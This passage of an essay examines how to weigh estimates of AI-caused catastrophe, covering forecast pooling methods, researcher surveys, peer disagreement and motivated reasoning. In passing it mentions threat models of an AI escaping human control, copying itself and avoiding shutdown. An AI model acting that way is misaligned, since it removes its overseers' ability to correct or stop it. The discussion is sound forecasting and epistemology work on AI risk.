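Even the linear rule gives a bad answer if people average the wrong quantity. Suppose one model puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a person who gives them equal weight wants to know the chance of surviving for 50 years. That chance is about 0.5 percent on the first model and 95 percent on the second, so the answer is 48 percent. If she first averaged the annual risks to get 5.05 percent and then calculated the chance of surviving 50 years at that risk, she would get less than 8 percent. The logarithmic pool of the annual risks would give her 59 percent,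 which is also wrong. She has to calculate the 50-year chance on each model before she averages, as with the steps of an argument.

### A headline figure of 1.6 percent

The choice of average changes the main result of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* about sixfold. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. The fund put the risk of catastrophe given AGI at about 15 percent and had said that an estimate such as 3 percent would greatly change its plans. Bates arrived at 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by an AI that escapes human control.

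He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Their answers ranged widely. He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked one person's answer for the first step, perhaps another person's for the second, and so on, and multiplied the six probabilities. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humanity has found no alien civilisations.

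A single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers at the other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100 percent. About half of the simulations therefore gave a risk below 3 percent, while around 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000 results as his headline figure. The table compares that figure with the alternatives, including keeping each respondent's six answers together.

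| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 1.6 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 2.3 percent | 17.3 percent |

Mixing people's answers lowers the estimate because the simulations separate beliefs that belong to the same worldview. For example, somebody who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a rogue AI to be hard to stop. Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to such connections. But the larger differences in the table come from the choice of average. When he asked people directly for the overall risk, their pooled answer was 23.2 percent.

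Bates described his results as possible worlds and concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in one where the risk is below 3 percent. On this description, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use. If a bag holds 5,000 tickets, each with its own chance of winning, and you draw one at random, your chance of winning is the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 chances. A few very good tickets can raise that mean substantially even if most tickets are nearly worthless. So the simulations, as he presents them, imply a risk of about 10 percent. He admitted that people could dispute his use of the geometric mean, and he cared more about the spread of the results than about any single figure.

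A logarithmic pool can also depend on how someone replaces the most extreme answers. A single answer of 0 percent could have reduced his whole pool to zero, so he changed every 0 to 1 percent and every 100 to 99. As a result, a person who answered 99.9 percent counted as more certain than one who answered 100. He doubted that this mattered much in his simulations, and he may be right.

### Pooling researchers' own numbers

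Logarithmic pooling lowered the estimate in Bates's essay but raised it in the example with 99 and 10 percent. Its effect on the AI debate depends on whose estimates are pooled. The seven individual estimates on Scott Alexander's 2023 list, from Aaronson's to Yudkowsky's, can serve as a rough test, with Christiano counted as 15 percent, the middle of his range, and Yudkowsky as 99. These people were not all answering exactly the same question, so the result is only an illustration.

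With equal weights, the linear pool is 34 percent and the logarithmic pool is 30 percent. Extremising the logarithmic pool with a value of 2.5 lowers it to 11 percent, while the same step raised the evenly divided pair to 95 percent. For this group's pool to reach 95 percent without extremising, Yudkowsky would need about 74 percent of the weight under the logarithmic rule and about 95 percent under the linear one, compared with an equal share of 14 percent.

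## Does disagreement among researchers oblige pessimists to lower their estimates?

Anyone averaging estimates of catastrophe has to decide whose to include. Most people who have studied the danger from AI put the probability of catastrophe well below 95 percent. If a pessimist should trust their judgement about as much as her own, she can't remain near-certain, however convincing she finds her arguments.

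### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published the results of its fourth round, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the answers.

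Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, an outcome nearly the same as catastrophe. The median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

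The pessimists' near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence with roughly present methods, and these estimates are not. But that condition can't explain most of the gap between them. A researcher who says 10 percent overall, and would say 95 percent on the pessimists' condition, must think the condition has at most a 10.5 percent chance of being met (0.10/0.95). That would be surprising in a group that gave even odds to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The answers are rough, though. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

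Even pessimistic respondents tend to give good outcomes some chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

A separate survey, reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3 percent raised existential risk, though a larger share worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Eleven percent raised malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think catastrophe is 10 percent likely and still worry mainly about more immediate problems.

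Most of these researchers don't specialise in alignment. People who do are more worried, but few seem to be near-certain. Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, asking two questions about AI destroying most of the future's value. The median answers from the 44 respondents were roughly 20 and 30 percent. Only five respondents identified as MIRI researchers, and two of those five gave answers of about 96 to 98 percent. A commenter on Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), apparently from MIRI, was very uncertain how many MIRI researchers had estimates above 90 percent.

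### Two attempts at persuasion

Survey respondents don't have to defend their opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people debated dangers to humanity and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Eighty were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 were experts. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Assuming that AGI or something similar arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimates more than fourfold, but only to about 1 percent.

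Neither side persuaded the other much. Some participants partly blamed the format, which spread their attention over 59 questions and relied on written comments.

The Institute then ran a smaller study about AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants worked together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

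| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Concerned participants | 25 percent | 20 percent |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

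Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about how soon AIs will far surpass humans, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. They also started from different general beliefs. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

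Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find dangerous abilities in an AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Part of the gap comes from how the study defined catastrophe and the deadline it set. It counted only extinction or a lasting collapse of civilisation that began by 2100, so a future with billions of powerless people didn't qualify. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but the sceptic expected this in 2450 and the concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants 40 percent, that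 AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years.

A pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 95 percent disagrees with both groups. The concerned participants gave powerful AI an 88 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Dividing their 20 percent estimate by that chance gives a risk of about 23 percent if powerful AI arrives. Counting permanent disempowerment would probably raise that figure, but it would have to more than quadruple to reach 95 percent.

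### When a peer disagrees

Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if she has roughly the same evidence as you and is about as good at judging it. On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga defends and David Christensen holds in a similar form, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Christensen imagines friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and another gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has good reason to assume that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

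A near-certain pessimist can't accept even one peer on these terms. If the peer says 20 percent, a simple average can't exceed 60 percent, even if the pessimist started at 100. If she starts at 99 percent and wants to end no lower than 95, she can give the peer only about 5 percent of the weight. In effect, she thinks she is about 19 times as likely as the peer to be right.

Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view. He objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the evidence the two people disagree about. If one of them has judged it correctly and the other hasn't, it is strange to tell both to meet halfway. For Kelly, a pessimist whose argument is strong may be entitled to stay near her original estimate. But someone with a weak argument can feel just as entitled. Kelly also accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence.

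Elga's view also allows an exception for deep disagreements. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable. Pessimists and superforecasters differ about AI in much the same way. A pessimist can therefore deny that a superforecaster is her peer without contradicting herself, though the superforecaster can do the same to her. It is harder for her to dismiss Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky about many of the dangers but has never been near-certain of catastrophe.

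We can't yet tell from past forecasts whom to trust. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected very advanced AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

### Why some agreement counts for little

One reader of Garfinkel's post suggested Soares as a second opinion, because he is very capable, entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached a similar estimate. Another replied that his agreement was little independent evidence, since MIRI was unlikely to choose a director who disagreed. If MIRI would have appointed only a pessimist, its director would be a pessimist whether or not the pessimists are right. Soares's agreement is still some evidence, because he had to be convinced in the first place, but it is weaker evidence than agreement from someone who came to the question independently.

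Selection affects the other groups too. People who find the case for catastrophe convincing are more likely to work on alignment. They may be less likely to work in machine learning, since anyone who expects the technology to kill everyone has a reason not to build it. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

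Who chooses to take part can have a large effect on a group's average estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began. In 2023, AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent in response to a similar question. The wording differed slightly, and AI advanced in the meantime, but part of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

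People who read the same estimates also give less independent answers. The tournament's organisers gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and by one reader's count, four of them were exactly 5 percent. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's argument with their own numbers. Twenty people who adjust one published estimate provide much less evidence than twenty who form their estimates independently.

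The AI researcher Richard Ngo described a related problem in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. Some people state the estimate their own reasoning supports, while others state one they have already adjusted towards the estimates of people they respect. If others defer to these adjusted estimates, they are deferring to people who were themselves deferring, and original thinkers lose influence.

### The case against modesty

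In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should hardly ever trust their own reasoning over the consensus of experts or peers. He thinks a consensus deserves trust only if somebody gains by correcting its mistakes. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit from it, so amateurs should rarely expect to beat the stock market. But central bankers may lose little by keeping a bad policy. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Bank of Japan. He had judged its monetary policy too tight, and he believes he was right.

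AI researchers make their careers by building capable systems, and nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. These are good reasons to give the survey medians little weight. But pessimists also lack feedback on whether they are right. When the Bank of Japan eventually changed its policy, people could look at the results, but nobody can check a 95 percent estimate of doom this way.

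Pessimists also say their critics have not engaged with the hard part of the problem, as Soares said of other people's research plans. The complaint is probably true of most people who answer large surveys, but not of Christiano, who has debated Yudkowsky at length and replied to *AGI Ruin* with a list of agreements and disagreements. A defender of Yudkowsky wrote under Garfinkel's post that Yudkowsky found Christiano's newer arguments about takeoff obviously invalid. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky should then be able to explain why well enough to convince Christiano, and asked whether this had generally happened.

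### How far to trust Yudkowsky

People who can't assess the arguments themselves may still see Yudkowsky's long experience as a reason to believe him. Ben Garfinkel, whose own estimate for this century was in the low to middle single digits, argued in his post that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel based this on Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with some deep insights building an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon transform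 the world. But progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps, including too little support for a sudden takeoff.

Garfinkel warned that he had deliberately chosen bad examples. One critic pointed out that the two that provided much evidence both came from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career. Ngo argued that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that many cautious people look reliable only because they have never made big claims. He thought pioneers are mainly useful for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and said that much of the effective altruism community had moved in Yudkowsky's direction. Another defender argued that people can't test most claims about AGI with simple experiments, so the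 quality of someone's arguments matters at least as much as their record.

These are strong replies, and Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main claim. The post set Yudkowsky's record against his experience without showing how to weigh the two. But Garfinkel still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that someone can be early to a theory because they are too confident, and that the first person to take it seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

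Some of Garfinkel's sharpest critics agreed with him that Yudkowsky was overconfident, which is the point most relevant to near-certainty. Ngo recommended correcting for the overconfidence and then giving Yudkowsky's worldview significant weight. Another commenter, who still ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people to listen to about AI, advised readers to think "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom". If earlier arguments convinced Yudkowsky just as completely and then failed, he should allow more for a mistake in his present one.

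Ngo doubted that the exact number makes much difference to most decisions. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic. That work does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so someone who is 99.99 percent sure of AI doom should value it at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth. Someone who is 95 percent sure should value it at a twentieth, and someone who is 50 percent sure at half.

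### Low estimates under the same pressure

The equal-weight view would also require optimists to raise their estimates. A superforecaster whose estimate is 0.12 percent, and who accepts one peer whose estimate is 20 percent, would have to move to about 10 percent, more than eighty times the original figure. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6 percent, would have to move to about 50 percent if he accepted a peer whose estimate is 98 percent.

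In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms thinks the blogger should, by his own standards, be closer to Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, because the blogger respects people who are far more worried, such as Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland. Harms doesn't ask him to be as confident as MIRI. The same reasoning would push Alexander above his own estimate of 20 percent, because he says that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic than he is. Deferring to Christiano would also give a higher estimate now than in 2023, because he has grown more alarmed since then.

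Many sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own estimates, though low, were still worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Votes or evidence?

Averaging the AI Impacts answers gives 18 percent, but this treats estimates as votes and leaves out people's reasons for them. A pessimist can reasonably ignore a majority that has never considered her argument. She has more reason to care if people who understand the argument still find a benign model credible, because that may mean she has given the model too little weight.

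Ngo treated Yudkowsky's pessimism this way, giving his worldview a weight of 15 or 20 percent, up from 10 percent, after further thought. If catastrophe is 99 percent likely on that worldview, it adds about 15 percentage points or more to the risk, whatever the other worldviews imply. A pessimist could treat a well-informed moderate's worldview the same way. If she gave it a weight of 15 percent and it implied more than a one-in-three chance of human survival, she would no longer be near-certain of doom.

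How far a pessimist should lower her estimate of catastrophe depends on how surprising she finds the disagreement. Suppose she gives a benign model a 3 percent chance of being right, and thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving if it is right and no chance otherwise. She also thinks that if the model is right, there is a 95 percent chance that well-informed critics will keep defending it after hearing her case. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance they would do so even if it were wrong, their continued defense raises the model's probability to about 5.6 percent, and she still puts catastrophe at 97 percent. If she thinks that chance is only 10 percent, the model's probability rises to about 23 percent, and her estimate of catastrophe falls to 89 percent.

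The 2023 study suggests that the first case is more realistic. The two groups understood each other's arguments and hardly changed their estimates, although at least one group must have been badly wrong. If people hold their opinions on AI risk this stubbornly, a critic's persistence is only weak evidence for a benign model, and a pessimist may need to lower her estimate only a little. But then her own persistence and her colleagues' agreement are also only weak evidence that her argument is sound.

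A change of mind is more informative. Both groups in the study thought that seeing their own peers change their estimates would be among the most informative events. Garfinkel likewise thought it reflected well on Holden Karnofsky's judgement that he had publicly dismissed AI risk, later took it seriously, and then wrote about why he had been wrong. By this standard, Christiano's growing alarm is better evidence for the pessimists than another survey of people who already agree with them. Even so, his estimate for AI built as quickly and easily as possible is close to 50%.

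## Do charges of motivated reasoning settle how worldviews are weighted?

After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups in the 2023 study understood each other well and still disagreed. People in that position often decide that their opponents believe what suits them. Pessimists suspect moderates of protecting their careers and their peace of mind, and moderates suspect pessimists of needing a cause. If only one suspicion were right, it might seem to show which side's weighting of worldviews to trust.

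Motivated reasoning happens when wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person looks for and judges evidence. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students were told that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

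In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was better done. Some of this may have been sensible, since a result that contradicts everything else a person knows is more likely to be mistaken. Ordinary caution and motivated reasoning can look the same from outside, so a charge of motivated reasoning is hard to prove.

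### Reasons to want good news

People who work on AI often gain from it. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of American adults. Someone whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has an obvious reason to prefer a model in which building superintelligence goes well.

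In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander described a non-financial motive for dismissing the danger of AI. If the danger is real, he wrote, it changes everything, but it isn't obviously real and changing everything would be inconvenient, so people assume it is false and then look for a reason. Some demand a precise mathematical model of the catastrophe, although they worry about AI entrenching social biases without having a model of that.

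Alexander admits that he treats warnings about falling sperm counts and disappearing insects the same way. He thinks the habit has some merit, because without it people would have drastically changed their lives for dozens of disasters that never happened. Governments forcibly sterilised millions of people because they feared overpopulation, and a more serious worldwide response would have done far more harm. But the same habit left the United States unprepared when COVID arrived.

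Hanania has always found the pessimists' arguments somewhat compelling but felt that they were wrong. He writes that his disbelief "could be motivated reasoning", because he hates the thought of giving up the subjects that interest him to concentrate on a narrow technical problem. He worked out his argument from ten independent objections only after years of disbelief. We would expect motivated reasoning to reach the conclusion before the argument, but the same thing happens when someone has a sound hunch and takes a while to explain it.

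### Reasons to want bad news

Alexander also imagined a sceptic saying that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade to save the world, and that AI happened to become his. Now that he is older and has his crusade, the sceptic would say, he can look briefly at the evidence on sperm counts and decide not to worry. The sceptic would ask him to understand that other people do the same with AI.

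Sempere writes that he felt social pressure in the debate over Carlsmith's method, where his circle expected him to simply accept Soares's criticism. He also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, tend to become more worried about AI. This bothered him because removing people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt many kinds of belief, true or false.

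Sempere had been involved in a rationality camp for young people connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. He quotes a co-founder of the Center, who had since left, as writing that the workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared about AI and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. This is one former insider's account, and Sempere notes that the camp separated from the Center after 2019 and has tried to correct such problems. He also warns that he is mostly reacting to a worldview he met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds in that form.

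Sempere's more important point applies even if nobody is biased. A small and intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he knew of no community that had put as much effort into arguments against. A member of his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. People who hear the case for AI doom and think it is nonsense usually move on, so those who stay have a prepared answer to every common objection. A fair-minded newcomer will then find the pessimists' case stronger than it would look if both sides had worked equally hard. The same forecaster added that this "doesn't mean the view in question is wrong", since defenders of evolution had also developed many answers to creationists.

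Raymond Arnold thinks the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is probably true, though he is less confident than they are. In *The title is reasonable*, he agrees that sensational claims spread more easily, but adds that people are also strongly biased towards normality, the feeling that everything will be fine and nothing big has to change. He says one could argue about which bias is stronger, but he thinks it is more important to consider each separately. He also rejects the suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated for effect, because their years of consistent writing show that they believe their title.

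Arnold is less even-handed later in the same post. He writes of a "giant Cope Memeplex", a set of comforting ideas that spread because people don't want to slow down or worry. He sees no more than a 9 percent chance that AIs will be nice enough to humans to prevent an extremely bad outcome, and says that people who disagree seem to him to be reasoning from a wish for comfort. He also gives arguments for his low number, such as how much an AI would lose by leaving the Earth's resources to humans, and the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on his opponents' motives.

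### Do people's jobs predict their answers?

If motives strongly affected estimates, people with different jobs should give different answers. The evidence on this is limited and mixed.

In the Pew survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar opinions of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the company experts weren't just more trusting in general. The company experts may have been defending their employers, but they may also know more about what companies do, or have taken those jobs because they already trusted the industry.

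*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
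| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first statement, people in industry were slightly more dismissive than academics. On the other three they were less dismissive, which is hard to explain if money drives their answers. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and his percentages imply at most 18 respondents from industry and 10 safety researchers, so differences of a few tenths could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, but the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the theory behind the worry, so some of them may not have encountered the arguments.

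AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had a much larger sample, found no sign that working in industry lowers estimates. The median estimate was 5 percent among both industry researchers and academics.

The biggest difference appears on the pessimists' side. The discussion under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gives averages by employer from Bensinger's 2021 survey. The five MIRI respondents put the chance of AI destroying most of the future's value by not doing what people intended at 80 percent on average, compared with 27.8 percent for respondents who named another employer. Working at MIRI may raise people's estimates, but the gap could also arise because MIRI hires people who are already more worried, and five people is a very small sample. Bensinger has suggested that knowing he was worried may also have influenced some respondents.

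Financial interest doesn't simply explain individual estimates either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build AI. Among researchers, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

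None of these surveys followed the same people as they changed jobs. A study that recorded researchers' estimates before they joined an AI company or MIRI, and again a few years later, would be much better evidence of how the job affects their estimates.

### How much a biased witness is worth

A charge of bias affects how much we should learn from the fact that someone holds an opinion. Suppose a woman gives a benign model a weight of 10 percent, and a researcher at an AI company tells her that present alignment methods will probably work on a superintelligence. She thinks an impartial expert would say this 80 percent of the time if the model were right and 20 percent of the time if it were wrong. If such an expert made the statement, it would be four times as likely if the model was right, and by Bayes' rule her weight on the model would rise to about 31 percent.

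But she also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the researcher would say this whatever the evidence, because of his job. The chances of hearing the statement are then

if the model is right: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if the model is wrong: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so her weight on the model rises only to about 14 percent. If she were certain that he would say it regardless, the ratio would be 1 and her weight would stay at 10 percent. It would not fall, because bias can make a person's statement uninformative without making it evidence for the opposite.

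Suppose the researcher tells her instead that the methods will probably fail. His job gives him no reason to say so, so he would say it only if he was judging impartially. The chance that he says it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, if the benign model is right, and 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, if it is wrong. The ratio is one to four, and her weight on the model drops to under 3 percent. In this example, testimony against a person's own interest counts as much as an impartial expert's, which is why people pay attention when somebody at OpenAI puts the chance of doom at 70 percent. For the same reason, a MIRI researcher who became more hopeful would be worth listening to.

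Discounting an estimate of AI risk because of someone's interests works only if the critic knows which estimates those interests favor. Some critics think AI companies gain from frightening stories because they make the companies' products seem powerful. A critic who attributes low estimates to greed and high estimates to advertising can explain any estimate this way, and so has no grounds for discounting one more than the other.

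If the woman hears from an optimist and a pessimist who are equally biased in opposite directions, the two ratios multiply to 1 and she is back at 10 percent. She then has to judge the arguments themselves, whose soundness doesn't depend on who makes them. Hanania's multiplication, for example, is wrong because some of his objections overlap, and it would be just as wrong if he had wanted to work on AI safety. Sempere thinks it is fair to trust people's arguments less if they seem to care more about controlling others than about the truth. That is reasonable when an argument is too hard to check, but unnecessary when the mistake is visible.

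Near-certainty is more exposed to the charge of motivated reasoning than a moderate position, because some of the pessimists' confidence comes from years of failed attempts at a solution, which outsiders have to take on trust. *The title is reasonable* quotes the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on workshops that MIRI held about how to build an AI that would let people correct its mistakes. The mathematicians who attended included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had a really good idea. Their failure is evidence regardless of what the organisers hoped for, and other people could repeat the attempt. But getting from those failures to 95 percent confidence takes judgement, and a reader who can't assess that judgement may reasonably ask whether the people making it have reasons to prefer one answer. The same material concedes that the world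 has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

### Tests that need no mind-reading

People can often check for bias without guessing at anyone's motives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers complained that AI Impacts' 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. It also notes that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders who promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. A funder could bias a survey by helping to attract worried respondents, but this would leave evidence. To avoid attracting such respondents, the survey team kept its invitations vague about the subject. It also looked for signs that people who answered differed from those who didn't, and found nothing that would change the results much.

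Writing predictions down beforehand is another safeguard, because it stops people from later believing they had expected whatever happened. Before Bensinger published his 2021 survey results, he described the survey and invited readers to guess the answers. One question asked how likely humanity was to lose most of the future's value because of too little technical safety research. One reader predicted a mean of 14 percent and a median of 6, but the real figures were about 30 and 20. He predicted a mean of 40 percent for MIRI's staff and 7 percent for the other respondents, but the actual means were 70 and about 19. He could see that he had underestimated both groups without anyone questioning his motives. He was predicting other people's opinions, but pessimists and moderates could also write down predictions about how the next generation of AI models will behave.

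They could also say in advance how much each result would change their weights. Suppose a pessimist gives a benign model 5 percent, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the repairs developers make to today's models will still hold two generations later. If she says that this would raise the model's weight to 12 percent, she has to lower it to 2 percent if the repairs fail, because

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.

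If she would keep it at 5 percent either way, she can't cite failed repairs as support for her view afterwards.

Applying one standard of proof to both sides is harder, but psychologists have found a technique that helps. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Telling students to be as fair as possible did little, but the bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked them at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

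Both sides in the AI debate could use that question. Hanania says that people with an elaborate story about the future have the burden of proof, and that we can dismiss most science fiction without knowing exactly where it goes wrong. A commenter on his essay replied that the future will be like science fiction either way. Arnold argues that moderates also have to believe something strange, either that very long-running trends will suddenly stop or that they will continue and make the world unrecognisable. A moderate who rejects doom because the story is elaborate should ask whether the same objection applies to a future in which millions of AIs solve alignment for us.

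A pessimist can't justify giving a benign model only 2 percent just because nobody has shown that alignment methods tested on weak AIs will work on a superintelligence. Nobody has shown that they won't work, either, and the two claims can't both get 2 percent, because one of them must be true. The pessimist needs a reason to think that failure is far more likely than success, and a moderate who wants to give the pessimists' model only 2 percent needs a reason to think the reverse.
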